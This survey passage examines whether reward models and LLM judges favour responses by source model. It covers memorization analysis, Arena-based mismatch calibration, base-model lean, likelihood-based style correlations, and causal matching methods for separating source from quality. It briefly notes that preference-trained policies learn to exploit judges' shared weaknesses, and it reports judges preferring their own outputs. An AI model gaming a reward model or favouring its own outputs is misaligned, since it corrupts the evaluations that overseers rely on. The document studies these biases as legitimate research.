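A reward model may not learn a shortcut that is available in its training data, so researchers have to examine the scores of trained models to find out whether they respond to authorship. The audit of the EmoPrefer judges did this for one small dataset. Four studies do it with general chat data, each comparing the scores with a different standard. None holds response quality fixed, so each leaves open some explanation other than favouritism.

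### Training with and without each pair

Verhoeven and colleagues asked what a reward model learns from a particular pair that it could not have worked out from the rest of the data. Their measure is counterfactual memorization:

CM = average P(chosen preferred to rejected) with the pair in the training data − the same average with the pair held out.

To estimate CM, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 copies of a reward model on different subsets of one dataset. Each pair was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from that of the other five. Suppose the 20 copies give the chosen response an average probability of 85%, and the other five give it 35%. Then CM is 0.50, and the 20 copies got this pair right only because they were trained on it. A pair with averages of 95% and 90% has a CM of 0.05, but so does a pair with averages of 20% and 15%, so they analyse the two averages as well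 as the difference.

The study used 57,900 pairs from PRISM, where the opening responses come from 21 models, and 137,000 English pairs from Community Alignment, where one Llama model wrote every response. The reward models were small, built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They were trained for three passes over the data to bring out memorization, although accuracy on held-out PRISM pairs was highest after one pass (65%, against 63% after three). A reward model trained in the usual way would presumably memorize less.

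The next step was to explain the results. For every pair, Verhoeven and colleagues recorded which models wrote the responses, how strongly the user preferred one to the other, and dozens of features of the text. A small neural network then predicted the two averages and the difference from these facts. A method called SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs, and the average absolute size of an input's share indicates its importance. These are the four most important groups for PRISM:

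| Feature group | Pair in training data | Pair held out | Difference (CM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| User's margin of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Model identity ranks first in every column, which is why Verhoeven and colleagues call it the strongest determinant. However, it predicts less than the user's margin when each is used alone. A regression on model identity alone explains 27% of the variation in the first average, 12% in the second and 2% in CM, while the user's margin alone explains 36%, 30% and 21%. An input can have large shares in a full regression and still predict little by itself if its effect depends on the other inputs, or if they offset it.

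When a response model that usually does well had lost a comparison, copies of the reward model that were not trained on that pair did much worse than usual, while copies that were trained on it did only moderately worse. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models associate the quirks of certain response models with users' approval and memorize the exceptions. They held out all of a user's pairs together, so the association carries over to new users. It is unknown whether it also carries over to new sources, because the held-out responses come from the same 21 models as the training responses. For this reason, they recommend that benchmarks hold out every response from some models.

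The rival explanation is that some of the 21 models simply write better answers. The reward models' ranking of them closely matches the users' ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. The reward models' errors don't show which explanation is right either, because even the best possible predictor would miss an upset that nothing in the text explains, as with EmoPrefer's counter-stereotypical pairs. The copies also fitted their training pairs less well when one model had written both responses. Relying on authorship would cause this, but two responses from one model are probably also closer in quality and so harder to rank.

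All the responses in Community Alignment come from one source, so reward models cannot learn differences in authorship from it. After the margin of preference, information about the user was the group of features that mattered most for memorization, even though the reward models never received it. Most of its effect came from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found nothing distinctive about these users' English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Using one source therefore removes the authorship shortcut, but reward models can still pick up traces of how the dataset was put together.

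Repeating the analysis with a 3-billion-parameter base model produced nearly the same ranking of features. But Verhoeven and colleagues warn that all these results are associations, and that researchers would have to make controlled edits to a reward model's internal representations to show what causes it to memorize.

### A small model that outscores its Arena rating

Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores that five reward models gave to various language models on AlpacaEval, and compared these averages with the language models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on human votes. The two mostly rose together. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter Google model given extra preference training with a method called SimPO. Its average reward sometimes exceeded that of models with much higher Arena ratings.

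The Mismatch Degree, defined earlier, measures this. It is the gap between a reward model's win rate for model O and the win rate implied by the Arena ratings, P(O), divided by the larger of P(O) and 1 − P(O). If O's rating is 100 points below the reference model's, O should win 1 / (1 + 10^(100/400)), or 36%, of comparisons. If the reward model prefers O in 80% of them, the mismatch is (0.80 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.69.

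The SimPO model is rated 57 points below GPT-4o-mini, so it should beat it 42% of the time. A Skywork reward model had a mismatch of 0.639 on this pair, which corresponds to a win rate of about 79% for the SimPO model. Zhu and colleagues chose this pair because it had the highest mismatch, and the same reward model's mismatches for other models against GPT-4o-mini were much smaller.

| Model compared with GPT-4o-mini | Mismatch Degree |
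|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | 0.639 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 0.225 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.032 |

The first and third rows share an underlying model, so most of the overvaluation seems to come from the extra preference training. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models on AlpacaEval, they again found preference-trained models of around 7 billion parameters near the top. They describe the bias as favouring a class of models rather than any individual one.

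This suggests a rival explanation in which the reward model doesn't recognise the source of a response. Preference training pushes a model towards whatever its judge rewards, so if judges share weaknesses, a model that has learned to exploit one judge will also do well with another. AlpacaEval's own judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave the SimPO model a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. An auditor would want to correct the scores under either explanation, but removing the SimPO model's responses from the training data would help only if the reward model had learned the preference from that data.

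The mismatch also has a technical weakness, because it is not zero for a reward model with no preference. A reward model that gave every response the same score would put every win rate at 50%, and its mismatch on the SimPO pair would be 0.14. The lowest mismatch among the five reward models, BTRM's 0.162, is barely higher. The mismatch also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 100% without changing which response the reward model prefers.

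A smaller test of judges that write out a verdict shows the same problem. It paired the SimPO model with DeepSeek-V3, which should win about 71% of the time based on the Arena ratings. Llama 3.1 8B split its votes 500 to 499, which gives it a mismatch of 0.296, but random voting would have produced the same result. Skywork's judge did overvalue the SimPO model, choosing it 662 times in 1,000. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, came close to the human figure, choosing DeepSeek-V3 76% and 78% of the time.

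### Correcting the scores with an offset

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, which they call calibration, is to add a constant Δ to every score of the overvalued model. They choose the Δ that minimises

(average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) − P(O))²,

where s_O and s_R are the two models' scores on the same prompt. In the example above, suppose the reward model prefers O by the same amount on every prompt. A win probability of 80% corresponds to a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, and one of 36% to a deficit of 0.58. The offset is therefore −1.96.

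In the new training labels, the response with the higher adjusted score on each prompt becomes the chosen one, so O keeps its win only if its original lead was above 1.96. Because these labels are all-or-nothing, O's win rate may not match the target. In the example every lead is 1.39, so O would lose every pair instead of winning 36% of them. With real scores the leads vary, and O keeps the wins where its lead was largest.

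Zhu and colleagues relabelled pairs for 20,000 prompts in this way and trained each reward model further on them. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on the same pairs with the model's own uncorrected labels. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs in which the wrong answer differs only subtly from the right one. In its "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

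| Reward model | Mismatch before | Chat, original | Chat, control | Chat, calibrated | Hard, control | Hard, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 68.7% | 68.9% | 73.9% | 47.6% | 49.3% |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 64.5% | 45.8% | 45.4% |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 60.8% | 61.4% | 63.2% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| GRM | 0.508 | 63.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 49.8% | 48.3% |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 60.0% | 58.5% | 60.2% | 35.3% | 34.8% |

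Calibration improved chat accuracy for all five reward models, and most for the one with the largest mismatch. Zhu and colleagues infer that calibration also makes reward models more robust to style. However, on the hard comparisons, which test that claim most directly, only Skywork beat its control.

For Skywork, the mismatch on the SimPO pair fell from 0.639 to 0.03. This mostly confirms that the training worked, because the new labels were meant to correct exactly this win rate. More interestingly, the win rates of two models not used in the calibration, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, also moved closer to their Arena values. Training on 55,000 real Arena votes reduced the mismatch only to 0.459 and lowered the average RM-Bench score from 69.9% to 60.4%. Zhu and colleagues think such votes include too few comparisons with the overvalued model.

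A constant offset penalises every response from a source, including the good ones. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones, and afterwards the ratio was 0.61. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.25 to 0.87. A reward model trained on the new labels could learn the opposite shortcut and score responses lower for containing emojis.

The right offset also depends on the type of prompt. The mismatch was 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning but 0.89 on factual questions. If the target win rate was the same for every category, the SimPO model won just over 60% of the mathematical comparisons and about 94% of the factual ones. Using a separate offset for each of six categories raised the average RM-Bench score from 71.4% to 72.3%.

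Calibrating the labels also helped a model trained on them. Zhu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Skywork's preferences. Its score on one measure of instruction following was 72.1% before training, 72.3% after training on the original labels, and 74.5% after training on the calibrated ones.

### Are the Arena ratings free of style effects?

All this takes the Arena as the human standard. Given the warning by Dubois and colleagues about its voters, its ratings very likely reflect how much people like a model's writing style as well as how good its answers are.

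No plausible correction for this would remove the overvaluation of the SimPO model. If an attractive style had added 50 points to its rating, then on quality alone it should win 35% of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, not 42%, and the mismatch would rise from 0.64 to 0.68. For the reward model to be right, voters would instead have had to underrate the SimPO model by nearly 290 points, because a win rate of 79% corresponds to a lead of 230. That is about the gap between GPT-4o and the tiny Gemma 2B in the ratings that Zhu and colleagues used.

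The standard matters much more for smaller mismatches. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's mismatch of 0.048 amounts to less than three percentage points of win rate, and a style effect of 20 rating points in the human votes would be enough to produce it. Calibration also passes the voters' tastes on to the reward model.

### Leaning towards relatives

Some of a reward model's preferences may predate the preference data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour the responses of the language model they started from. Reward models based on Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 ranked eight models' responses to each of 977 prompts.

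The comparison is between reward models that rank the same responses. Suppose, using invented figures, that reward models based on Tülu give Tülu's responses an average rank of 4.0 and Llama's 3.0, where 1 is best, while those based on Llama give them 4.4 and 2.8. Both groups rank Llama's responses higher, and those responses may well be better. But each group ranks responses from its own base model higher than the other group does. Response quality alone cannot explain this difference, since both groups rank the same responses.

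Malik and colleagues found this pattern for all three families. They describe the effect as slight but statistically significant, and show its size only in charts.

They also compared reward models trained on Tülu 3's 270,000 preference pairs with others trained on 80,000 pairs that the Skywork developers had selected. Those trained on the Tülu pairs, which include responses by Tülu itself, ranked Tülu's responses higher than the Skywork group did. Within each group, reward models still tended to favour their own base model's responses. A preference for a source can therefore enter a reward model by at least two routes, the preference pairs and the base model, and a content-blind probe of the dataset can detect only the first.

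However, a reward model inherits its base model's knowledge and mistakes as well as its style. Malik and colleagues' best reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was right on 71.6% of the benchmark's mathematical questions, slightly more often than one based on the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (69.9%). Such a reward model may rank Qwen's answers highly because it can recognise correct arguments that other reward models miss. If Qwen has learned something false, its answers will repeat the error and a reward model built on it may fail to penalise them. Comparing the rankings on questions with known answers, separately for right and wrong responses, would help to distinguish these explanations.

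A reward model's lineage also affected training. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve an early version of Tülu 3 that averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks. Nine reasonably accurate reward models from the same lineage raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three based on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2 than any of these nine but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style could be part of the reason. A fixed bonus for the family's style would not be enough to explain the gap, because every response from the policy would receive it and it would cancel out when training compares them.

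### Text that one model finds more likely than others do

Fein and colleagues measured resemblance to a source without asking who had written the text. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so they could ask how likely a given response was under each of ten models. For response y to prompt x and model m,

s_m = log P_m(y | x) / number of bytes in y.

Dividing by the number of bytes makes long and short responses comparable, as well as models that divide text into tokens differently. Plain, predictable text is likely under every model, so they subtract the median for the other nine:

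Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models.

Suppose a response of 1,000 bytes has a log probability of −500 under m and a median of −550 under the others. Then Δs_m is −0.50 − (−0.55) = 0.05, so the response resembles m's writing more than the panel's. The last step is to calculate the rank correlation between Δs_m and the reward. If it is positive, the reward model tends to score text higher the more it resembles m's writing.

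They did this for five reward models, using 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to 2,400 prompts from real users. The table shows five of the ten models on the panel.

| Text resembling | AllenAI (Llama) | Skywork (Llama) | Skywork (Qwen 8B) | Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
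| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Average absolute value, all ten | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The average correlations are small. Squaring a correlation roughly estimates the share of variation it accounts for, which is about 1% for the averages and 14% for the largest correlation, 0.37.

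Every reward model has its highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not the base of any of them. Their correlations with their own bases are not unusually high. The correlation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averages 0.15 for the two reward models built on it and 0.14 for the two built on Qwen. This suggests that a shared model family explains only a small part of what Fein and colleagues detected. The result is compatible with that of Malik and colleagues, who found only a slight lean and measured it with responses the base models themselves had written.

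Differences in quality, which were not controlled for, could explain some of the pattern. Text to which a capable recent model assigns a higher probability than weaker models do may simply be better. Consistent with this, the three Skywork reward models have negative correlations with Llama 2, an old model, and positive ones with Llama 3.1. But quality cannot easily explain the whole table, because the sign of the correlation differs between reward models for Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama 2. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, scores only 26% on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Yet its rewards track resemblance to particular models about as closely as those of the best reward models do, so the correlation doesn't seem to require much ability to judge quality.

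The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable under Bradley-Terry training. If a reward model gives higher scores on programming questions, and Qwen assigns code a higher probability than the other models do, reward will correlate with resemblance to Qwen even if that resemblance never affects which of two answers wins. Fein and colleagues encountered this problem with length. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between length and reward was 0.32 across prompts but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. Their style data contains two responses to every prompt, so one could similarly check whether the response with the higher Δs_m also gets the higher reward.

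### Why the bias may resist a linear fix

Removing a single direction from the hidden states reduces some biases, including those towards length and certainty, but Fein and colleagues class model style among the biases that are hard to reduce this way. They argue that style is entangled with content and may also have several sources, which vary with the prompt and do not combine linearly. For example, the features that make a poem Qwen-like may have little to do with those that make a proof Qwen-like, in which case one direction cannot represent both.

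The experimental support for the claim that style bias has no simple linear form is mixed. For each bias, a linear classifier was trained to detect it in the hidden states of five reward models, and a second was trained after the direction found by the first had been removed. The first classifier for length was almost perfect in four of the five models, with an AUROC of 0.996 or more. The first for style reached only 0.66 to 0.85, which fits the claim. But the second classifier for style fell to about 0.53 in four of the models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas a bias spread over many directions should have left more to detect. In the fifth, Skywork's Llama-based model, it scored 0.62.

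Position bias started as low as 0.64 in one reward model, and Fein and colleagues class it as simple. When they removed a direction for sycophancy, helpful agreement with the user fell along with the harmful kind. They report no such test for style, so a linear correction might remove a useful part of the style bias.

### How large the effect looks

Favouritism towards a typical source is modest in all four studies, though the units differ. The average correlations in Fein and colleagues' data correspond to about 1% of the variation in reward. Malik and colleagues call the preference for related models slight. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the two Llama models' win rates under the reward model differ from those under Arena voters by only two or three percentage points. In Verhoeven and colleagues' study, the identity of the models matters more than any other group of features, but by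 itself it explains only 12% of the variation in how well their reward models handle unseen pairs, and some of that must reflect real differences between the 21 models.

The effect can be far larger for particular sources. The Skywork reward model gave the SimPO version of a Gemma model a win rate 37 points above the one humans gave it, while the gap for the ordinary version was a quarter as large. The larger figure matters more to a developer who uses a reward model in reinforcement learning, because the policy will also go through preference training, and reward models overrate preference-trained models most.

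## Matching and stratifying responses to separate source from quality

A reward model may score source A's responses above source B's because it favours A's style or because A's answers are better. Researchers in medicine and economics often face the same difficulty when they compare non-randomised groups. They usually address it by comparing similar members of each group, such as treated and untreated patients of the same age. An auditor can likewise compare responses of equal quality from different sources.

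The auditor first chooses the estimand and lists the confounders, meaning anything that affects both the factor under study and the reward. The auditor then checks for overlap, which means that every relevant kind of response occurs both with and without the factor. After matching or stratifying the responses, the auditor checks that the groups have become similar, and only then looks at the rewards and estimates the effect. This order removes the temptation to try several matchings and keep the one with the most striking result. The write-up should state how many responses had no match and what kind they were, because the estimate doesn't apply to them.

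### Headers compared within each source

In a hypothetical audit of 200 responses, we want to estimate the effect of headers on reward. Source confounds this estimate because source A uses headers more often and its responses also score higher for other reasons.

| Source | With headers | Without headers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 responses, mean reward 2.1 | 20 responses, mean reward 2.0 | 0.10 |
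| B | 20 responses, mean reward 1.1 | 80 responses, mean reward 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Both | 100 responses, mean reward 1.9 | 100 responses, mean reward 1.2 | 0.70 |

The naive difference of 0.70 is seven times the difference within either source. The other 0.60 arises because most of the responses with headers are A's, and A's responses score a full point higher with or without headers. Averaging the differences within strata, here the two sources, gives the stratified difference:

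stratified difference = Σ w(s) × [mean reward with headers in s − mean reward without headers in s],

where w(s) is the share of stratum s in the population of interest. The weights make no difference here, but they would if headers raised the reward by 0.10 for A and by 0.50 for B. The average effect would then be 0.30 over all 200 responses, 0.18 over those that have headers and 0.42 over those that lack them. A developer who worries that a policy will learn to add headers needs the last figure.

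Stratifying by source does not remove confounding within a source. If source A adds headers mainly to its more thorough answers, the 0.10 still partly reflects quality, and the auditor has to stratify by quality as well. The strata soon outnumber the responses. Two sources, eight prompt types, five quality levels and four length bands make 320 strata for 200 responses.

### Propensity scores and weighting

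The usual remedy is the propensity score, the probability that a response has headers given its measured confounders x:

e(x) = P(T = 1 | x),

where T is 1 for a response with headers and 0 for one without. Among responses with the same propensity score, the measured confounders have the same distribution with and without headers. The auditor can therefore stratify or match on this one number, usually after estimating it with a logistic regression or a similar classifier.

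Another use of the propensity score is to weight each response by the inverse of the probability of the treatment it received. With R for the reward, the inverse-probability-weighted estimate is

average of [T × R / e(x) − (1 − T) × R / (1 − e(x))].

In the example, e(x) is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each of A's 80 responses with headers gets a weight of 1.25 and each of B's 20 gets a weight of 5, so each source counts as 100 responses. The weighted mean reward is 1.60 with headers and 1.50 without, again a difference of 0.10.

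The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model of the reward. Let m₁(x) be the predicted reward of a response with headers and m₀(x) that of one without. The estimate is

average of [m₁(x) − m₀(x) + T × (R − m₁(x)) / e(x) − (1 − T) × (R − m₀(x)) / (1 − e(x))].

The auditor gets these predictions by fitting a model to the rewards. The first two terms give the effect that the model predicts, and the others correct it using the prediction errors. Suppose the model predicts an m₁ of 1.9 and an m₀ of 1.2 for every response, which implies an effect of 0.70. With the right propensity scores, each of the two corrections subtracts 0.30, and the estimate is 0.10. If the predictions are right but the propensity scores are wrong (say, 0.5 for every response), the errors average to zero within each source and the estimate is again 0.10. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.70.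 The name refers to these two chances of being right, and neither helps with a confounder that the auditor didn't measure.

### Checking balance and counting what is left

After matching or weighting, the auditor checks each confounder for remaining differences. The standard measure is

standardised mean difference = (mean with headers − mean without) / √(average of the two variances).

In the example, 80% of the responses with headers come from A, compared with 20% of those without them, which gives a standardised difference of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After weighting, both shares are 50% and the difference is zero.

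*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole procedure. Yang, Qin and colleagues tested whether models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, than on similar bugs outside it. Before seeing any model's answers, they matched 199 of 200 benchmark bugs to outside bugs from the same software project, with descriptions of similar length and fixes made within a year of each other. They removed about half of the pairs because a description gave away the answer, and one more because both its entries concerned the same underlying bug. The remaining 100 pairs had standardised differences of at most 0.116 on ten covariates. GPT-4.1 located the right file for 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for the gap ran from −3 to +23 points, so they called the result inconclusive.

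Matching responses on one confounder does not guarantee that the others are balanced. Yang and colleagues kept only the EmoPrefer pairs with descriptions of similar length, but the content-blind probe's score fell by barely a point because the sources remained as unequal as before.

### Sources compared at equal correctness

The same arithmetic can estimate the effect of source. In another hypothetical audit, two sources each answer 100 questions and a checker marks every answer right or wrong.

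| Answers | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 answers, mean reward 3.0 | 50 answers, mean reward 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 10 answers, mean reward 1.5 | 50 answers, mean reward 1.0 | 0.50 |
| All | mean reward 2.85 | mean reward 1.75 | 1.10 |

A's answers are correct 40 percentage points more often, and correct answers score 1.5 points higher in reward. This difference in correctness accounts for 0.60 of the naive gap, and the stratified gap is the remaining 0.50. The stratified estimate is less certain than it looks because A gave only ten wrong answers. If rewards within each cell have a standard deviation of 1, its standard error is about 0.16.

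The auditor should also match on the question, since hard questions can distort comparisons between equally correct answers. If the two sources' errors are independent, both are right on 45 of the 100 questions and both are wrong on 5. The other 50, on which only one source is right, drop out, so the estimate covers only the questions where the choice between answers matters least for accuracy.

The remaining 0.50 could equally be a reward for A's style or for quality that a right-or-wrong mark misses. Suppose the reward model gives one point for a sound explanation, and that among both correct and incorrect answers, 80% of A's contain one but only 30% of B's do. This difference would produce a gap of (0.8 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.5, accounting for all of the remaining 0.50 without any preference for style. A feature worth half a point would explain the whole gap only if it occurred in all of A's answers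 and none of B's.

Experts can rate the explanations in a sample of answers, and the auditor can then stratify by those ratings too. A gap between sources that keeps shrinking as the quality measures improve probably reflects mostly quality. If the gap persists after the obvious measures are included, it looks more like an effect of style, although the auditor can't rule out having missed some aspect of quality.

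Errors in the quality measure can also create a gap between sources. Suppose the reward depends only on true correctness, 3.0 for a right answer and 1.5 for a wrong one, so the source has no effect. If the checker misjudges one answer in ten, half of the answers from A that it marks wrong are really right, compared with a tenth of B's. A's average reward is therefore higher than B's by 0.60 among answers marked wrong and by 0.13 among those marked right. Averaged over all the answers, the stratified gap is 0.29, all of it due to the checker's errors.

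### Matching on text

Some confounders, such as the subject of a prompt, don't fit into a few strata. Researchers usually represent the subject by an embedding. They measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. They also often set a caliper, the largest difference they will accept between two matched items. A tighter caliper produces closer matches but fewer of them.

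Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used matching and stratification to study how chatbot users react when a model refuses a request. Users often leave after a refusal, but people who make risky requests also tend to leave early when the model complies, so the prompt is a confounder. Kireyev recorded each prompt's embedding and a moderation score for its riskiness. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

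The comparison is possible because models choose their words partly at random. In ten conversations, a version of GPT-4 received the same request, word for word, for the synopsis of an invented cartoon episode. It refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev argues that among near-identical prompts, whether the user gets a refusal is close to random.

Matching on the moderation score alone paired very different prompts. In the logs of the model Vicuna-13b, it matched a request for Python code to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve. Both scored about 0.012, but their cosine similarity was only 0.28. Two other pairs that Kireyev sampled had similarities of 0.34 and 0.39. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 and scores within 0.01 of each other produced much closer pairs, including identical prompts with different outcomes. It also left only 61 pairs from 537 refusals.

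Two prompts with the same propensity score can differ as much as two with the same moderation score, but matching on a well-estimated propensity score balances all the measured confounders on average. A moderation score measures only risk, so matching on it leaves differences in subject and purpose that may affect whether users stay. Matching responses only on length or on one judge's overall score would have the same problem.

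The choice of method changed Kireyev's results. Across the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough data, the estimates from score matching typically differed from the doubly robust ones by 4.4 percentage points, and those that also matched on embeddings by 1.2. For the model Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after other replies, but the doubly robust estimate of the difference was 3 points, with an interval that included zero. Kireyev also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched prompts.

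Kireyev suggests using the same design for verbosity, hedging and formatting. To study headers, an auditor could draw many responses to each prompt from one model and compare those with headers to those without. This holds the prompt and the source fixed. The model may still use headers more often in thorough answers, so the auditor needs to measure quality here too.

Matching responses from different sources is harder than matching prompts, because a response's text contains both the style being studied and the quality that must be held fixed. Modarres and colleagues found that embeddings of whole responses contain a good deal of information about who wrote them. If two responses from sources A and B have nearly identical embeddings, it is therefore likely that A happens to write like B in that case, and comparing them would miss much of the style effect. The auditor should match exactly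 on the prompt, and then on correctness and the claims each response makes.

Using only one close match also wastes data when several are available. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes TextMatch, a method for comparing the citations of scientific papers. TextMatch retrieves a small set of candidates, ranks them by similarity of meaning, and averages over all the close matches, giving more weight to the most similar ones.

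### Studies that hold quality fixed

Few studies apply these methods to source preference, and nearly all of them are about language models acting as judges. Nobody seems to have matched responses on measured quality and then estimated the effect of source on a reward model's scores. The work on judges is still relevant because judges label much of the preference data that reward models learn from.

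*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. On mathematics questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model seldom made a mistake that the others avoided.

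The 86% looks like strong favouritism, but it comes only from questions that the judge had answered wrongly. A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose the wrong solution whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared both with the same right answer:

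excess preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

Across 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. This average covers large differences between judges, as a selection of results shows. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

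| Judge and test | Own wrong answer | Excess over another's | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points | 145 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points | 210 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH-500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |

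One wrong answer can be worse than another. A judge might also prefer its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when judging, and would then favour that answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers from other models that were wrong in the same way, and got consistent but less precise results. Their control is weaker on open-ended tasks, where other language models decided which response was inferior.

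Quality ratings can replace right-or-wrong marks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts the consensus of several other models from a judge's scores for its own responses, which also removes any taste that those models share with the judge. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings of 5,364 responses by nine models and fitted the regression

judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ × (own response) + λ × (response from the same family) + error.

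Here δ accounts for how strict or lenient a judge is overall, β measures how closely its scores follow the human ratings, and γ measures its preference for its own responses over others of equal human-rated quality. The full model also has a term for each dimension of quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses and those of other models in their families, while Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down.

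These estimates depend on the human ratings. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because they gave nearly everything high marks. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.28. Noise in the ratings shrinks β and leaves some of the real difference in quality in γ, so a strong model such as GPT-4o could appear to favour itself only because it writes better responses.

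### The same responses before different judges

An auditor can avoid measuring quality by keeping the responses fixed and changing the judge. Malik and colleagues did this by comparing how reward models built on different base models ranked the same responses. For the instruction-following questions in their benchmark, they held quality roughly constant by taking all the responses to a prompt from one model.

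*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison between judges. Judges from four model families each compared responses from all four families on 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and no judge scored its own text. The table shows the average share of support that each family's responses received, with ties and verdicts that reversed when the order changed counting as half.

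| Family | From its own judge | From the other judges | Lift over other judges | Naive lift over other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | 0 points |

The naive lift compares the support a judge gives its own family's responses with the support it gives other families' responses. It mixes bias with response quality, and has a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength. Qwen's judge looks heavily biased and Yi's looks fair because Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst. Comparing judges on the same family's responses removes this difference in quality, and the Qwen and Yi judges then favour their own families equally.

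The true lifts may be larger, because more than half of the verdicts reversed when the two responses swapped places, and counting these as ties hides any preference the judge had. Some of the lift could also reflect knowledge that a judge shares with other models in its family, which may help it recognise answers that other judges undervalue. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts, the estimated family effect hardly changed, but the two annotators had agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Controlling for how probable each response was under the judge reduced the effect by 61%. Much of the preference is therefore associated with text that is more probable under the judge, although this doesn't establish the cause.

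*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a prewritten list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than the others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for judge strictness and selection quality and excluding two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for every criterion on two adjacent scores. With those two included, the same analysis gave 0.18 points, but self-preference was not significant in a version that let the effect vary between judges.

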